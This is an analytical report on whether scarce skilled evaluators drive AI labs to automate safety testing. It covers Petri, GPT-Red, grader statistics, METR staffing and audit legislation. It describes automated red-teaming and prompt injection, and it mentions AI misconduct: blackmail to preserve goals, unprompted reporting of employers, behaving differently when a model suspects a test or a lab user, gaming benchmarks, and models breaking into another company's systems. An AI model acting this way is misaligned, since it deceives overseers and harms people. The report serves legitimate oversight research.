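# Whether a Shortage of Skilled Evaluators Is Pushing AI Labs Toward Automated Safety Evaluation

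## What safety evaluators do and which parts can be automated

AI safety evaluation means testing AI models for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour and weak safeguards. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, run these tests before they release a model and often continue afterwards. They report the results in a document called a system card. Third-party evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also test models. Evaluators might test whether a model can break into a company's network, mislead the person it is working for, or help a novice grow a virus.

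People used to do most of this work by hand. They wrote the questions, attacked the model, read its responses and judged them. Models now do a good deal of all four jobs, and a common explanation is that too few people have the skill. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) makes the usual argument that manual red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures before others do, is slow, expensive and hard to repeat because it needs skilled professionals, long planning and a lot of time. This argument treats scarcity, slowness and expense as one problem, but a lab can have one without the others. A fully staffed lab might still automate because software can run overnight, and a lab short of virologists might find that virology is the one area it can't hand to a model.

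### One test from start to finish

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that tests a model by holding simulated conversations with it. The company diagrammed the manual and automated procedures side by side, using the example of testing whether a model would resort to blackmail to preserve its goals.

Before anyone can test a model for blackmail, someone has to think of that risk, which takes foresight about how people will use the model and what could go wrong. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concluded after a December 2024 workshop that a company organising a red-teaming exercise is in effect predicting its model's impact on the world. Those predictions determine who joins the team, which scenarios they try and what the developers do with the findings, so a harm that nobody predicted can go untested. A model can suggest risks, but in both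 versions that Anthropic compares, people choose the hypothesis and sketch the scenario, in which a model named Alex oversees email at a fictional company called Summit Bridge.

Writing the test means turning that sketch into an environment a model can act in. A researcher working by hand builds the tools and fills the inbox with invented emails, documents and bait. Petri generates all of this during the conversation. The work requires engineering skill, which models have, and judgment about what makes a test fair and informative, where they are weaker. Two studies from 2026 measured this judgment in models, though neither dealt with dangerous abilities.

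In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) had coding assistants write evaluations for 20 AI agents, which are programs in which a model carries out tasks with tools. Without guidance, as few as 17.5% of the evaluations ran and gave meaningful results on the first try. The assistants used a dozen or more metrics per agent and favoured measures such as response time over whether the agent had done its job. Some planned a thoughtful scoring rubric but then wrote code that counted keywords. When the researchers supplied written procedures, templates and current documentation, the success rate rose to 65%, though about a third of the attempts still failed. Much of an evaluation researcher's know-how can therefore be written into files that a model reads, which weakens the idea that every new test needs another scarce expert.

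In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the whole job, including the choice of subject. It built a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with scoring rules) and revised it over ten rounds. Without human direction, it produced tasks on which Claude Opus 5, which took no part in building them, scored 98 out of 100. A test that easy cannot distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. The researchers then chose the subject themselves: whether authors' replies resolve peer reviewers' criticisms. The score was 83.1 when the agent had a one-sentence brief and 65.9 when it had a detailed brief and a hand-picked list of sources. On another subject, research ideas that had already failed, the same change lowered the score only from 90.7 to 84.4.

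A low score can also mean a broken test, so Li and colleagues had model judges inspect each version. The judges found tasks whose supporting files revealed the answers, and a cited book chapter that was actually a website's home page. But they ran on the same model that wrote the tests, so they may miss the same flaws. As of October 2026, a model can write a test from start to finish, but a person who knows what to measure still makes the test much better.

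The next job is elicitation, which means getting the model to show what it can or would do. The blackmail test requires a plausible company with plausible colleagues for the model to meet. Testing safeguards takes an attacker's ingenuity and patience. Testing dangerous abilities takes the technical skill to remove obstacles such as refusals, which reveal little about what the model knows. According to OpenAI, when UK AISI ran a hacking exercise in July 2026, the institute's staff wrote the instructions, listed which simulated networks were in and out of scope, opened a live internet connection and switched off the filters that block cyber misuse, while the models did the hacking. Automation has come furthest in elicitation. Petri's auditor model can invent tools, fake their results and rewind a conversation to try another approach, and OpenAI has trained a model, GPT-Red, specifically to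 attack other models.

A person or a model must then grade the output. Most careful readers can recognise blackmail in a transcript, but few can tell whether a laboratory protocol would work. For *Bloom*, a companion tool to Petri, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) scored 40 transcripts by hand for how strongly the model showed a given behaviour. They then compared their scores with those of 11 model graders. The best grader, Claude Opus 4.1, reached a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. The team had tuned its prompts on that model's earlier mistakes, which inflates the figure. Some of the few large disagreements were over highly technical transcripts, which a lab would want a specialist to grade.

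Interpreting the result is a separate skill, close to that of an experimental scientist. While running Petri, Anthropic saw models try to report their fictional employers for wrongdoing. A grader could count the cases, but to learn what caused them, the researchers changed one feature of the scenario at a time. They found that some models reported even harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy, and suspected that the models were following a familiar story pattern more than a consistent aim of preventing harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the best overall score in the same tests, but it also tended to speculate about whether it was being tested. Such evaluation awareness may change how a model behaves, and the scores don't measure how much. Models can propose explanations and run the follow-up experiments, but a person still has to decide whether a score measures what it appears to measure.

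In the last step, the lab's management decides whether to release the product, delay it or add safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how specialists' scores on biological scenarios were used to assess ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 before launch. A model can summarise the evidence for such a decision but cannot be held responsible for the consequences. That responsibility stays with management, however many evaluators the lab hires.

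### Four groups of evaluators

The word "evaluator" covers at least four occupations.

| Group | Main task | Where they matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Expert red-teamers | Attack the model and its safeguards | Elicitation |
| Domain experts, such as virologists or physicians | Judge whether an answer is correct and dangerous | Choosing the risk, grading |
| Evaluation researchers | Design tests, build the software, analyse results | Writing the test, interpretation |
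| Auditors | Check a lab's methods and claims independently | Interpretation, release |

OpenAI separates some of these roles in its external testing. Domain experts tried their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that answers any request, then scored how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. OpenAI distinguishes this work from red-teaming, which is meant to stress safeguards. For its open-weight model gpt-oss, it asked outside assessors to review its methods, because few organisations beyond the major labs could have rerun the experiments. This kind of review is auditing, which requires people who can find gaps in someone else's argument.

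A shortage in one group has little effect on the others. METR's difficulty in hiring, for example, is evidence about the supply of evaluation researchers but not of virologists. The groups also differ in whether a model can do their work. A lab can check an automated red-teamer's output by testing whether the attacks work, but it needs a human virologist to check the output of an automated one.

Auditors differ from other evaluators because their value lies partly in their independence from the lab. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that outsiders would see its results as neutral. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work inside the company as "embedded assessors". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme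 offered far more restricted access than OpenAI had promised. Restricted access can limit auditing as easily as a shortage of auditors can, and automation does not fix restricted access or conflicts of interest.

### The main automated methods

The oldest method is the fixed question set. People write the questions and scoring rules once, and a program applies them to every new model. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found 40 such benchmarks for the safety of AI agents alone, published between April 2023 and March 2026. They cost little to repeat, but they become less useful as models approach full marks or train on the questions. Replacing them can be expensive. The head of EquiStamp, a testing company, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that a harder version of one popular hacking benchmark would need unpublished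 software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

A model grader is a model that scores another model's output against written criteria. It makes open-ended tests practical because people don't have to read thousands of answers. It also adds a second source of error to every result.

In automated red-teaming, a model or search program writes an attack, observes the target model's response and revises the attack. Earlier programs searched for strings of characters that would break the target's defences, and often needed access to its internals. Recent attackers are language models that converse with the target, as a person would.

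An automated audit combines the last two methods and tests a model's general conduct, not just its safeguards. A researcher writes short instructions in plain English, an auditor model simulates the users and tools, and a grader model scores the transcripts. Anthropic's first trial of Petri, a tool for these audits, ran 111 such instructions against 14 models, and the company says testing a new hypothesis takes only minutes of hands-on work. Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Bloom, a narrower tool, generates many scenarios around a single behaviour and reports how often that behaviour appears.

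### Attack success rate and Cohen's kappa

Claims that machines match or beat human evaluators mostly rest on two statistics, and both are easy to misread.

The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attacks, so it depends on what counts as one attack. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. A chart in OpenAI's announcement of the same system, also titled *GPT-Red* (2026), averages over all attempts instead. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the expected average over attempts is 1%, but the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A program can make its hundredth attempt as readily as its first, so its rate per scenario reflects how many attempts it makes as well as its skill.

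*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate the same quantity, with the same kind of goal, number of allowed attempts and definition of success. The measurements must also be valid, which depends heavily on the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack worked. A more lenient judge raises the rate even when the model hasn't changed.

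Cohen's kappa measures how well two raters agree after subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose people read 1,000 answers and find 50 of them, or 5%, harmful. A grader that calls every answer safe misses all 50 but agrees with people on the other 950, so observed agreement is 0.95. Chance agreement is the probability that both say "safe" (0.95 × 1) plus the probability that both say "harmful" (0.05 × 0), which is also 0.95. Kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.95) / (1 − 0.95) = 0.

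A useful grader might produce this instead:

| | Grader says harmful | Grader says safe |
|---|---|---|
| People say harmful | 40 | 10 |
| People say safe | 30 | 920 |

Raw agreement rises only slightly, from 95% to 96%. Chance agreement is now 0.05 × 0.07 + 0.95 × 0.93 = 0.887, so kappa is 0.073 / 0.113, or about 0.65.

The same problem appears in published work. Zhou and colleagues report that their model grader matched the experts' majority on 75% of 200 individual judgments about which of two evaluations was better. The experts preferred the guided system's evaluation 79.5% of the time, so a grader that always chose that system would have matched them slightly more often. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.88 between human and model labels on whether each of 100 research papers proposed a benchmark. Even on this easy question, the 95% confidence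 interval runs from 0.76 to 0.99.

### How to test the shortage explanation

Saying that a shortage of evaluators causes automation means that labs would have automated less, or later, if more skilled people had been available at the pay on offer. Nobody can test this by experiment, but the claim has consequences that one can look for.

1. Evaluation posts stay unfilled even as the pay for them rises.
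2. Labs name the shortage among their reasons for automating.
3. Automation has gone furthest in the fields where experts are scarcest.
4. Human testing stalls while automated testing grows.

Unfilled posts would show that a shortage exists, but not that it is driving automation. High pay alone would not show a shortage, since a lab that can fill its posts at a high salary has a cost problem instead. The third prediction best separates the explanations. If speed and volume are the motives, automation should go furthest where a program can check success, however many people are available. Software can check whether a prompt injection (text planted in an email or web page to hijack a model that reads it) succeeded, for example by verifying whether a file left the system. In virology, by contrast, there are few experts, and only they can grade the answers. Slow automation there would count against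 the shortage claim, though less so if labs had tried to automate and failed.

Causes other than a shortage of evaluators could also explain the move to automation, and they are hard to separate. Labs release models faster, and some testers told Axios that they now get days with a new model instead of weeks. Human attacks cost more per attempt, although the computing power for larger automated tests is also becoming expensive. Labs want attacks as training data, in quantities that OpenAI says human exercises cannot supply. If they need millions of examples, no labour market could meet the demand, and "shortage" is the wrong word. Automation also spares staff from reading disturbing material. It helps with secrecy too. OpenAI has outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and reviews what they publish, and an internal tool needs neither precaution. The tools may also be better than people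 at parts of the job. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a July meeting held by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions benchmarks on which models have already surpassed the expert graders.

The evidence on these causes varies in strength. Vacancies and salaries can show that evaluators are scarce, but not why labs automate. Labs' statements give motives, but only as the company chooses to present them. System cards also contain only what a company chooses to publish. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined three of them to see what developers include about their chemical and biological tests and what they omit. Changes in staffing and testing time are harder to fake, but most of the other possible causes would produce them too.

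Evidence on quality also has gaps. A contest between people and machines shows only which finds more under one set of rules. An agreement study shows whether an automated grader matches people, who may be wrong. In planted-flaw tests, researchers train a model to have a hidden defect and then see whether an audit finds it. These tests have a known right answer, but the flaw is artificial. Incidents are real, but they are discovered unevenly, and nobody knows how many similar failures went unnoticed.

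## How scarce skilled evaluators are

The clearest evidence that some evaluators are hard to hire comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Business Insider visited its office in July 2026. A Chinese-language summary of the story, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), reports that METR had 35 people and advertised salaries of up to $503,000. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, said that METR could raise the money it needed and would ideally be many times larger, but that there were too few suitable people to hire. Governments, companies and religious groups had asked for more help than the team could give. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage already limited how many questions the team could study, particularly about how models reason internally.

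METR's job postings and fundraising give some idea of whether suitable people are really scarce or only expensive.

### METR's pay and vacancies

One METR research post, with a salary of $285,548 to $503,116, was listed on 10 March 2026 and was still online on 12 June, according to Jobera's copy of the listing, *Member of Technical Staff* (2026). That is a long time for such a well-paid job to stay open, but METR's earlier postings set no deadline and promised to review applications on a rolling basis. If the 2026 listing worked the same way, METR may have hired several people through it.

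A growing shortage should push pay up, but METR's job postings don't clearly show that it has. METR once advertised for research scientists at $158,000 to $365,000, and the top of its 2026 range is 38% higher. Another old METR posting offered $209,000 to $555,000, and the top of the 2026 range is 9% lower than that. The jobs may differ in seniority, so neither comparison is strong evidence. Still, METR was prepared to pay about half a million dollars well before its salaries made the news.

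Labs can also offer stock, which at a fast-growing AI company can be worth more than the salary. METR describes its base pay as "competitive with top AI labs" on its careers page, but as a non-profit it has no shares to give. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Business Insider that more lab employees might be willing to join, even without stock, if there were a clear system of regulation. Some of the talent shortage Barnes describes is therefore probably a shortage of people willing to give up their stock, and many of those who are unwilling already do similar work inside the labs.

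Nine months before Barnes played down METR's need for money, METR told donors in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. The full $15 million would pay about 30 people at the top of the 2026 salary range, with nothing left for computing or rent. METR accepts computing power from frontier AI companies but refuses donations from them and their employees, which rules out some of the richest potential donors. Other donors may have met the request by August, when Barnes spoke, in which case both statements are true.

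Some of METR's recruits come straight from the labs. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes leaving for METR and argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. Some people will evidently go without stock to do work they believe in. But these moves shift evaluators from labs to outside organizations without increasing the total supply.

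METR also looks for people who have never worked on AI safety. 3Blue1Brown's *METR*, a page on the website of a popular mathematics channel, challenges visitors to speed up a small program that runs on a graphics chip, or to cheat their way to a high score without the AI reviewer noticing. Many mathematicians and programmers could attempt this, but experienced evaluators can still be scarce, because newcomers need supervision and 35 people who are already behind on their work can train only a few at a time.

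### Money and trust at other organisations

Not every organization has METR's problem. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that designs standards for AI audits, was short of money at the start of 2026. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of operations. That budget comes to about $464,000 per person per year, including all costs. At that rate, the missing $5.5 million would pay for nearly 12 person-years of work, which AVERI could not afford however many good candidates applied.

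Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, concludes that too few people have the skills to staff a demanding system of outside audits. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one", with few people able to answer either the technical questions or related questions about corporate governance. These are informed opinions, and nobody quoted in the article gives a count of auditors or unfilled posts.

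Independent evaluators are also harder to find in a small field. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the top AI companies. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a safety test, and OpenAI brought in METR to help investigate. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR said that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. Critics have also criticized evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long interest in AI risk.

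AI companies and safety officials answer that the research community has always been close-knit, and that people from frontier labs are well suited to judge what models can do. The experience that makes someone a useful evaluator does often come from working at a lab, so the size of the pool depends on who is choosing. A government that rejects anyone with recent lab employment, a spouse in the industry or links to effective altruism will find far fewer evaluators than a lab that cares only about skill.

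The pool of evaluators looks larger if it includes ordinary contractors. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients, as do many other companies. Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many existing evaluations leave out important things, such as how often a model creates software vulnerabilities or how much its responses vary from prompt to prompt. Contractors can probably learn to measure both, but it is much less clear whether they could judge if a model is hiding its intentions.

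Headcount may not be the main problem for government evaluators either. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the centre's staff recently began giving informal reports to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Hiring more evaluators would not address those concerns.

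Audit teams also need a mixture of skills, so a count of evaluators can hide a shortage in one of them. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviews Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a role that has no counterpart. This is a demanding standard, and an auditor with a narrow brief might not need to meet it. But if Chiodo is right about full audits, a firm with 50 excellent software engineers still couldn't carry one out if nobody there understood how the lab trains its models.

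### Domain experts

Domain experts work in a different labour market. A lab that wants physicians to grade medical answers can buy a few hours of their time through a firm that supplies experts to AI companies, and the physicians keep their existing jobs. Vacancies are therefore a poor measure of how scarce these experts are. Better measures would be their hourly rate and the time it takes to assemble a panel.

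A general shortage of physicians for this work is implausible, because medicine employs millions of people and grading an answer about drug doses takes no knowledge of AI. Virology is a much smaller field, and only some virologists have practical experience with dangerous pathogens. The lab also has to trust them with answers from a model whose safeguards are off. But a lab might need only a dozen such people. Supply would be tight if several labs wanted the same dozen in the same week, which is more likely now that labs release models so often.

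METR required research and engineering ability, but its job advertisements list expertise in areas such as cybersecurity, cybercrime and fraud only as a bonus. This suggests that finding people with subject knowledge is not METR's own main difficulty.

In cybersecurity, specialists' work is available but expensive. EquiStamp told Axios that it would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments to buy unpublished flaws for its harder hacking benchmark. One frontier AI company dismissed the problem, saying its model could find new flaws on its own. This is a small example of a lab proposing a model as a substitute for a specialist's work. Either the high price of the flaws or the company's confidence in its model could explain the proposal.

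For some tests, variety among evaluators matters more than deep expertise. *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again* quotes an expert report to the state, which found that thousands of people are willing to evaluate AI risks, "dwarfing the scale of internal or contracted teams". The report also cites their range of backgrounds as a benefit, since developers often differ from the people their systems harm most. Few of these volunteers would have the skill to judge a virology protocol, but they could find out how a chatbot treats people like themselves, and there seems to be no shortage of evaluators for that kind of test.

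### The demand that law adds

Legislators have begun to require outside audits, which will increase the demand for auditors and evaluation researchers.

| Measure | Status in November 2026 | Work for outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Passed in July 2026; audits start in 2028 | Check each year whether a company keeps its own safety promises |
| Massachusetts Mass Wins Act | Before a conference committee of the state legislature | Audit compliance each year and evaluate models for catastrophic risk about every four months |
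| Federal FRONTIER Act | Unlikely to pass in this Congress | Audit how the largest companies monitor and reduce risk, and judge whether their practices are good enough |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary; published in July 2025 | Test models that pose systemic risks, with exceptions |

These measures call for different amounts of skill. Illinois asks an auditor to compare a company's conduct with its own written commitments, which resembles the compliance work that accountants and lawyers do in other industries. Irwin calls this a fairly light requirement, though stronger than any before it. The FRONTIER Act would also have auditors decide whether the largest developers' practices are adequate, which requires a view of what adequate practice looks like. Massachusetts would go furthest, requiring evaluators to assess catastrophic risk three times a year and giving them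 advance access to models and the power to question companies.

For a rough estimate of that work, suppose the Massachusetts bill passes and covers five developers. Each would need one compliance audit and about three risk evaluations a year, for a total of about 20. Irwin reports that six METR staff were due to receive employee-level access under an arrangement announced in October. If each developer needed a standing team of six, that would take 30 people, nearly as many as METR employed in August. The METR arrangement may not be a good guide to the size of a statutory audit, but a few dozen specialists is a lot for this field, though very few compared with the audit profession as a whole.

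New legislation may increase demand for skilled evaluators. The California Senate voted 31 to 7 for SB 813, a bill on AI safety standards and a state commission to oversee them, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, are working on a bill with its own system of independent auditors. But such provisions are often removed before a bill becomes law. New York's RAISE Act, for example, originally required outside audits but lost that requirement before the governor signed it.

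The EU Code allows for a shortage of evaluators. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. If a developer searches early and still fails to appoint any, it may go ahead without them, but it must treat the missing outside check as an added source of uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. The exception is evidently meant for developers that search in good faith and find nobody. A developer that would rather not involve outsiders could also use it, so its effect depends largely on how thorough a search regulators expect.

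The audit laws cannot explain much of the automation that has already happened. Anthropic released Petri nine months before Illinois passed its law, and the first Illinois audits are still more than a year away. The laws also require outside auditors, so a lab cannot comply by automating its own tests. The laws are more likely to encourage automation through recruitment. New audit organisations will try to hire skilled evaluators from their current employers, including the labs, and a lab that loses evaluators has more reason to automate their work.

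### Proposals to enlarge the supply

The most common proposals would make evaluation a recognised profession. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. The clearinghouse it proposes would accredit evaluators and provide funding, so that they depended less on the companies they test. Accreditation adds no evaluators at first, and a strict scheme might exclude some current ones. Later, however, a recognised qualification and a steady income would give a young researcher or an experienced security engineer a reason to choose this career.

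Other industries show that private auditors can work under public supervision. American securities law relies on private firms, overseen by a non-profit board, to audit companies, and the Defense Department is building a similar system to certify contractors that handle sensitive information. Financial auditing, however, has long-established rules and a large profession to recruit from. Krywko notes that AI auditing has no standard for a rigorous audit. Universities could train people in at least part of the job, and Frazier's courses at Texas already teach some of the skills.

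The bill from Jacobs and Beyer would have the government do some of the auditing to give independent organisations time to grow, but the government would have to recruit from the same small field. Many supporters of independent auditing also doubt that a government agency could move quickly enough or keep politics out of its staffing. Miles Brundage, who founded AVERI, sees several ways to encourage AI companies to hire auditors, and Fortune points to pressure from insurers and investors. That pressure would increase demand for auditors before it increased supply, though reliable demand persuades organisations to train people.

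Painter expects the field to grow very quickly once either industry norms or government rules are in place, but Irwin warns that training may take longer than many people realise. Nat Purser, AVERI's director of US policy, calls continuous auditing "a really intensive ask" but not an insurmountable one. Painter's optimism seems reasonable if most of the new evaluators come from the labs, because they would need little training, but less so if the labs are meant to keep their evaluators too.

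Elon Musk has suggested that labs in the United States and China review one another's models. These reviews would draw on perhaps the largest group of qualified people and would need no new training. But Curi reports that some observers think this is unlikely, because the companies compete so fiercely.

### Time, access and computing power

Many evaluators say they could do more with their current staff if labs gave them better conditions. Testers told Axios in July 2026 that, besides facing shorter testing windows and rising computing costs, they often share a single connection to the model and reach its request limit before they can run a large or thorough test.

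More staff would help only partly. Suppose a shared connection allows 10,000 requests in the five days before release. A team that doubles in size can choose its requests more carefully and read the answers faster, but it still gets no more than 10,000. Automation would not raise the limit either, since a program would only reach it sooner than a person. A lab testing its own model sets its own limits, so it has a better opportunity to automate than outside evaluators do, even if both are equally short of people.

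Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says these difficulties all arise because companies choose whether to let outsiders test their unreleased models, so evaluators have to "stay on their good side". If he is right, a law that guaranteed access would do more for outside testing than a recruitment drive. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an earlier statement explaining that METR did not claim to be an auditor, similarly lists hiring as one of several factors that would determine whether METR expanded this work. The others included whether governments required access, whether they preferred to run audits themselves and whether the companies wanted to cooperate.

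A METR review from October 2026 shows how limited access can constrain skilled evaluators. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's case using only the company's internal risk report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. More reviewers with the same document might have caught additional errors in the argument, but they could not have checked whether the document matched what was happening inside the company.

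Chiodo told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. If he is right, the labs' own staff are part of the constraint, because engineers who spend time with auditors have less time for other work.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a capable, misaligned model could do harm during training or internal testing, before release. If he is right, outside evaluators would need to test models throughout development. That would ease the rush before each launch but require more access and probably more staff.

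Some questions have no reliable test yet, even for skilled evaluators. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the benchmark. Cotra has experience with this work, having written METR's risk report of May 2026.

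The non-profit lab Transluce found another obstacle in August 2026. Its researchers gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones don't. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field doesn't really know how to solve this.

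The lack of methods is also partly a staffing problem, because somebody has to invent them. Parikh complained that METR had research questions it had no one to study, and METR has called developing the science its top priority. Retraining accountants to check compliance would free up few of the people who can do that research. The shortage Barnes describes and the gap Cotra describes may therefore be largely the same problem.

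### What vacancies and salaries can show about the labs

The evidence of a shortage is strongest for experienced evaluation researchers, because METR has unmet demand for them at salaries of up to half a million dollars. For auditors, the evidence is mostly a forecast that the stricter bills, if passed, will require more people than the field now has. METR's difficulty hiring researchers is almost no evidence of a shortage of expert red-teamers. Among red-teamers, cybersecurity specialists are expensive, virologists may be scarce at busy times, and physicians are probably easy to find.

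It is harder to draw conclusions about the labs' decisions from these groups, because METR is not a lab. It competes with labs for the same people and cannot match the stock they offer. Anthropic and OpenAI could have well-staffed teams even while METR has unfilled posts, and their success in hiring may be one reason METR struggles. High salaries may also reflect how much AI companies can spend on anyone with research skills, whether or not they work on safety.

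Vacancies also depend on ambition, since an organisation that wants to grow to many times its size will have unfilled posts in almost any labour market. Automation can also raise or lower the number of vacancies. A lab that builds a good attack program may stop advertising for red-teamers, which would hide a real shortage from the job listings. The same program may also produce thousands of results that need checking, and the lab may then advertise for more evaluators than before. Stronger evidence that a shortage led to automation would be a lab that advertised for people to do a particular task, failed to find them and then built a tool to do it.

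## The reasons labs give for automating

OpenAI and Anthropic have both explained why they built tools to do evaluators' work, and neither mentioned a post it couldn't fill. They mainly complain that people work too slowly and produce too little. A shortage could cause either problem, because an understaffed team is slow too. For each reason, it helps to ask whether the problem would go away if the lab could hire all the skilled evaluators it wanted.

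### OpenAI's reasons for building GPT-Red

When OpenAI announced GPT-Red in July 2026, it called existing approaches to red-teaming "not scalable" and said they created a bottleneck. The company explained that human exercises are "time-intensive" to design and run, which delays the discovery of new failures and the safeguards against them. It said these exercises also yield too few attacks, with too little variety, to train a model to resist attacks.

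More staff would solve only part of the first problem. A larger team could run several exercises at once and find more failures each month, but each exercise would still take time because people have to design it, carry it out, study the results and change the safeguards. OpenAI doesn't say whether it is more concerned about how few exercises it can run or how long each one takes.

Hiring would help even less with the second problem. A model rewarded for resisting attacks soon learns the patterns it has seen. Wallace and colleagues argue that existing collections of attacks, whether written by people, written by models or gathered from real use, are too small, so a trained model stays vulnerable to attackers who adapt. GPT-Red's training requires a steady supply of new attacks on a model that keeps changing.

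Suppose a training run needs a million attacks and a skilled person takes half an hour to write each one. Writing them all would take 500,000 hours, or a year's work for 250 people, and the model would change long before they finished. Even a lab that employed those 250 people would have a good reason to generate the attacks with a program.

Wallace and colleagues also mention "the costs of human red teaming", but only in passing, as the reason earlier researchers turned to automation. GPT-Red was expensive to train, using about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs. Post-training shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text. Each additional attack may now cost very little, but a lab that only wanted to save on red-teamers' wages would probably have started with something smaller. OpenAI also says it will continue human and third-party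 red-teaming.

### What OpenAI said in 2024

OpenAI's earlier *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) gave a quite different account of what people and machines are each good at. It introduced two papers, one on the company's work with outside experts and one on a new automated method. OpenAI expected people to contribute variety and machines to contribute scale. It wrote that automated attackers tended to repeat known strategies or invent new ones that didn't work. Its new method tried to correct this by rewarding the attacking model for attacks that differed from its previous attempts.

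By July 2026 OpenAI was saying that people couldn't supply enough variety. The supply of red-teamers may have tightened in the preceding 20 months, but a simpler explanation is that the tools improved. The change is also smaller than it looks, because in 2024 OpenAI wanted a variety of people, who knew different sciences, languages and regional politics, while in 2026 it wanted a variety of attacks for training. A program that can write thousands of prompt injections may still be unable to identify which political rumour is dangerous in a particular country.

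The 2024 post also describes how OpenAI can reuse experts' work. After an exercise with outside red-teamers, OpenAI checks the quality of the data and can turn it into automated tests for later models. An expert who spends a day finding failures may therefore help test several models. This reuse would make sense even if experts were neither scarce nor expensive.

In one passage, OpenAI warned that as models reason better about difficult subjects, people will need more knowledge to judge whether an output is dangerous. If so, fewer domain experts will be qualified, even if nobody leaves the field. OpenAI listed this as a limitation of red-teaming and did not offer automation as the remedy.

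### Frequent automated tests and occasional expert studies

OpenAI gives speed as a reason most clearly in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rules for tracking biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities that could cause severe harm. It revised the rules partly because "More frequent deployments require scalable evaluations." OpenAI was releasing models more often because advances in reasoning let it improve them with less training than before.

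The framework divides capability tests into two kinds. "Scalable Evaluations" are automated tests that measure a rough stand-in for the dangerous ability, with a score set in advance that signals possible danger. "Deep Dives" are slower studies, such as expert red-teaming, laboratory experiments or assessments by outside organisations. Every model the framework covers must undergo the automated tests before release. A group of senior staff reviews the results and decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. The group can stop there if the scores are low, or ask for a deep dive if it wants more evidence.

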